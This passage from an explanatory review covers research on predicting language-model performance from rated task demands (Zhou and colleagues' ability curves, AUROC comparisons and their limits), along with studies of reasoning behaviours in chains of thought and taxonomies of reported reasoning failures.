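Next, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions. The models were six from OpenAI, ending with o1, five of Meta's Llama 3 models, and four small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand and fitted a logistic curve:

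success at demand d = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here k sets how steeply the curve falls, and the model's ability on that scale, a, is the demand at which success drops to one half.

Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure on a question that needs both logic and chemistry could be due to either. The level 3 point on the logic curve, for example, therefore uses only questions that rate 3 for logic and no higher than 3 for anything else. The same rule left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for knowledge of natural science.

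On those questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an average accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike the results of factor analysis. One study of language models found three underlying factors and another, a few months later, found only one, probably because it used a different sample of models.

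### An invented example with two demands

Suppose a model has these success rates on two scales (all the numbers in this example are invented, and both curves have k = 1):

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |

This model would score 92% on a logic test split evenly between level 1 and level 2 questions, and 38% on one split evenly between levels 4 and 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores might conclude that the model reasons well or badly, depending on which score they saw.

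To predict the result on a question that makes both demands, we have to combine the two curves. The simplest formula that Zhou and colleagues tried takes the chance of success on each scale separately and calculates the geometric mean, which for two scales is the square root of the product:

| Question | Logic | Science | Chance from logic | Chance from science | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
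| A seating puzzle | 3 | 0 | 73% | 92% | 82% |
| A fact about a rare mineral | 1 | 4 | 95% | 18% | 42% |
| An unfamiliar chemical reaction | 3 | 4 | 73% | 18% | 37% |

The profile predicts the low figures and also explains them, since the model lacks the science that the last two questions need. But 42% looks too high for the mineral question, because skill at logic can't make up for a missing fact. The problem is worse with all 18 scales. If the chance were 95% on 17 scales and 18% on the last, the geometric mean would still be 87%.

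On the real data, this formula's predictions were off by about 21 percentage points on average. The formula was better at ranking questions by likelihood of success than at estimating the probability itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore made their main predictions with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It learned from each model's results how the 18 ratings and unguessability together affect success.

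### Predictions on new tasks and benchmarks

To test a predictor, we can pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and check whether the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. The AUROC is the share of such pairs that the predictor ranks correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

Zhou and colleagues compared their ratings with two predictors that use the text of the question: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the purpose, and a classifier that used numerical representations of the words. They also tried much simpler ratings. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

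| What the predictor uses | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question, read by the fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Representations of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

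The ratings did best on benchmarks that the predictor had never seen. Their probabilities there were off by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Training the predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

This result is less impressive when compared with the last row, where a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o, given without a rubric, yielded 0.70 on new benchmarks. Using all 19 detailed ratings instead raised this by only about 0.05, and for two of the six reasoning models the single rating did slightly better. The detailed ratings helped much more on familiar tasks, where the predictor could learn which demands mattered for each kind of question. On new benchmarks, their main advantage may be that they can help explain why a model will fail, which a single difficulty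 rating can't do.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary named after the method, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed. This figure is probably the AUROC, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 405B on familiar tasks, and not the share of predictions that were right. Someone who always predicted success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time.

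### Why reasoning tests disagree

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the research as settling whether AI can reason. It concludes that AI can reason up to a point, and that studies that disagree have tested different levels of the same abilities. The ratings of well-known benchmarks give this some support. GSM8K's school word problems rate low on every reasoning scale, while problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad mostly rate 4 or 5. A nearly perfect score on GSM8K is therefore little evidence that a model can do harder reasoning.

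OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, has an easy half and a hard half. The easy problems mostly rate 3 on the logical and quantitative scales, and more of the hard ones rate 4. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues explain that the model's ability lies in this range, where its accuracy falls most steeply as demand rises. A much weaker or much stronger model would lose less accuracy between the two halves.

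A harder test doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions, and developers often cite scores on it as evidence of reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning, so a model may improve on it simply by knowing more science.

Zhou and colleagues also apply this analysis to the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They find that adding disks or checkers mainly increases volume, while the reasoning demands stay between about 2 and 4. They therefore see the collapse in accuracy as the ordinary decline that comes with more volume rather than a failure of reasoning.

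This is less convincing. Volume can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a short River Crossing puzzle harder than a longer Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The River Crossing puzzle rates higher for understanding what other people want, because its rules restrict who may travel with whom, but it seems unlikely that the model failed for lack of social understanding. Counting length as separate from reasoning is also a choice made in the rubrics. Keeping many dependent steps in order is part of what most people mean by reasoning, and it is the subject of the theorems about written steps.

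### Who rates the questions, and on whose scale

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the questions, although it was also one of the 15 models tested. Replacing it with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater hardly changed the predictions, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did only moderately worse. When they shuffled the options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed closely with its old ones. The ratings are therefore fairly stable and not peculiar to one model.

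Stable ratings can still miss what makes a question hard for a model. People chose the scales based on research into human and animal minds, and such scales may leave out how common a version of a task is. Shifting letters by two places in a cipher takes the same logic as shifting them by three, but GPT-4 almost always failed at the two-place shift, which is less common. The atypicality scale might capture some of this difference if the rater knows which shifts are common. On the spatial reasoning scale, one of the 18, failures did not increase with higher demands, though relatively few questions tested it.

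As a rule of thumb, each level should also be ten times rarer among people than the one below, so that between 1% and 10% of the world's people could answer a question between levels 1 and 2, and between 0.1% and 1% could answer one between levels 2 and 3. Nobody had checked this against data when Zhou and colleagues wrote the rubrics. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the scales using people's results on school tests and other published tests. After the correction, current models ranked higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities. A level 4 in knowledge and a level 4 in logic are therefore not equally rare among people, so comparing a model's levels on the two can mislead.

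The people who take such tests don't represent the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses some of their data but avoids this step as too fragile, and instead compares models directly with 13- and 14-year-olds who took an international school test. On the seven groups of scales where the comparison was possible, the best models overtook students at about the top 20% mark between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

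### What a single number hides

A model with an ability of 4 fails half of the level 4 questions. How much easier the questions must be for it to answer reliably depends on the slope of its curve. The invented model above has an ability of 4 in logic but reaches 95% only at level 1. With the same ability and a steeper curve (k = 3), it would reach 95% at level 3.

Fitting one scale at a time can also attribute failures to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that rates 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science, because it lacks the natural science. The method records this as a failure in formal science, since that is the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the natural science curve. The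 more uneven a model's abilities are, the more its profile understates the unevenness. This is a serious weakness because language models are known for uneven abilities.

The strongest models raise a different problem, because no question in the battery rates above level 5. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* profiled 21 models and found that at least one model scored above level 5 on every group of scales. Such a score is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the fitted curve and on an assumption Zhou and colleagues add to every fit, that success falls to zero at level 20. They propose adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. Until someone does this, the method can locate the limits of models from 2023 to 2025 much better than those of the models that proved theorems in autumn 2026.

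### Behaviours in the chain of thought

Profiles of this kind use only the final answers, but other researchers look for patterns in the reasoning that models write before answering. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) analyses about 170,000 chains of thought, along with reasoning by people. It labels elements of four types: properties that valid reasoning should have, control over one's own reasoning, ways of organising the material, and operations that transform it. These elements predicted correct answers better for people than for models, so a good plan in a model's text is weaker evidence of a right answer than the same plan from a person.

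Training can make such behaviours more common without making them more useful. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which could also read images, and six benchmarks. GPT-4o checked each of 15,282 responses for nine behaviours. For each behaviour they calculated its "lift", the accuracy of responses that show it minus the accuracy of those that don't:

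| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, ordinary models | Lift, text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 points |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 point |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 points |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | About the same | About the same | +80 points |

The ranges are across benchmarks. Reasoning training made the first three behaviours much more common, although they had the lowest lift of the nine. Well-judged confidence had one of the highest lifts, but training hardly changed how often it appeared.

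The 80-point figure is suspiciously large. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response, so it could easily have labelled confident reasoning as weak because the answer was wrong. The label would then partly reflect whether the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that well-judged confidence was rare in responses that reached the right answer by luck, but GPT-4o also labelled which answers were lucky. Using a judge without the correct answer would be a fairer test.

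The other behaviours have low lift because models hesitate and correct themselves more on hard problems, where they also make more mistakes. To remove this effect, Nyandwi and colleagues had a small Qwen model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared the eight answers to each problem with one another. With reasoning training, the model was 27 points more accurate when it corrected itself, compared with 8 points without that training. Expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to the reasoning model's accuracy.

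Self-correction therefore looks more useful than its overall lift suggests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reasoning models also reached the right answer after a detected error more often than ordinary models did (41% against 18%). On a logic test, they did so less often (11% against 25%). The benefit thus depends on the task, and counting how often a model writes "wait" is no substitute for measuring how often it recovers.

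### Sorting the failures that people report

We can also collect reported failures and sort them, rather than measure success at each level of difficulty. The February 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman sorts failures in a grid, by type of reasoning and kind of failure. The reasoning can be informal, which includes intuitive and social judgements; formal, such as logic and mathematics; or embodied, which concerns space and the physical world. The kinds of failure are the three described earlier: fundamental, application-specific and robustness. If a model solves a word problem about Sophie but not the same problem about Omar, the failure would belong under formal reasoning and robustness.

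The grid is useful for finding related work, and it includes failures that a demand profile would miss, since changing a name in a problem leaves its demands the same. It is less useful for describing a model. It gives no rates, so failure on one question in a thousand looks the same as failure on half. A crowded cell may only mean that many researchers have studied that kind of problem. Nobody has tested one set of models on all the cells, so we can't compare a model's weaknesses across the grid.

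Many of the entries also concern older models, and a failure can move to a different category as models improve. For example, failures on tests about other people's beliefs reflected a missing ability in GPT-3 but reflect a lack of robustness in newer models. A sorted list of failures would be more useful if each entry gave the model, the date, the failure rate and the change that triggers the failure. Researchers could then repeat the tests on every new model.

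### Predicting where a model will fail

People are bad at predicting a model's failures without help, according to several experiments reviewed by Zhou and colleagues. In Nicholas Carlini's online *GPT-4 capability forecasting challenge*, people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that people who had seen some of a model's answers tended to overestimate how well it would do on other questions, particularly with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences. They argue that the best model for a user is the one whose successes the user can predict most reliably, even if another model scores higher.

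How hard people find a question only partly predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. Another paper in *Nature*, also led by Lexin Zhou and published in 2024, tested models on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. The success rate fell as the questions got harder, roughly along a logistic curve. But larger models still failed some easy questions, so a user could not assume that a model would correctly answer every question below a certain difficulty. People's predictions of the models' performance also became less reliable as the models became more capable.

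Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people could not reliably tell from a model's explanation whether its answer was right, and that longer explanations made them more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

Trained predictors do better. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, a small language model was trained to predict a larger one's mistakes from the questions alone, and it identified nearly half of them. In another, a predictor was more accurate than the models' own confidence across more than 100 tasks. A system with such a predictor could send a question to a stronger model or to a person when failure looks likely.

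These predictors would be much less accurate on the paired questions from the earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did far worse in *The Riddle Riddle* when a few changed words removed the trick. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar wordings would typically get the same ratings even when a model answers them differently. The altered riddle might be rated slightly more atypical, but its logic is easier, so a predictor based on demands could well predict that the model would do better on it. To predict the failure, it would need another scale for how closely a question resembles a famous one with a different answer.
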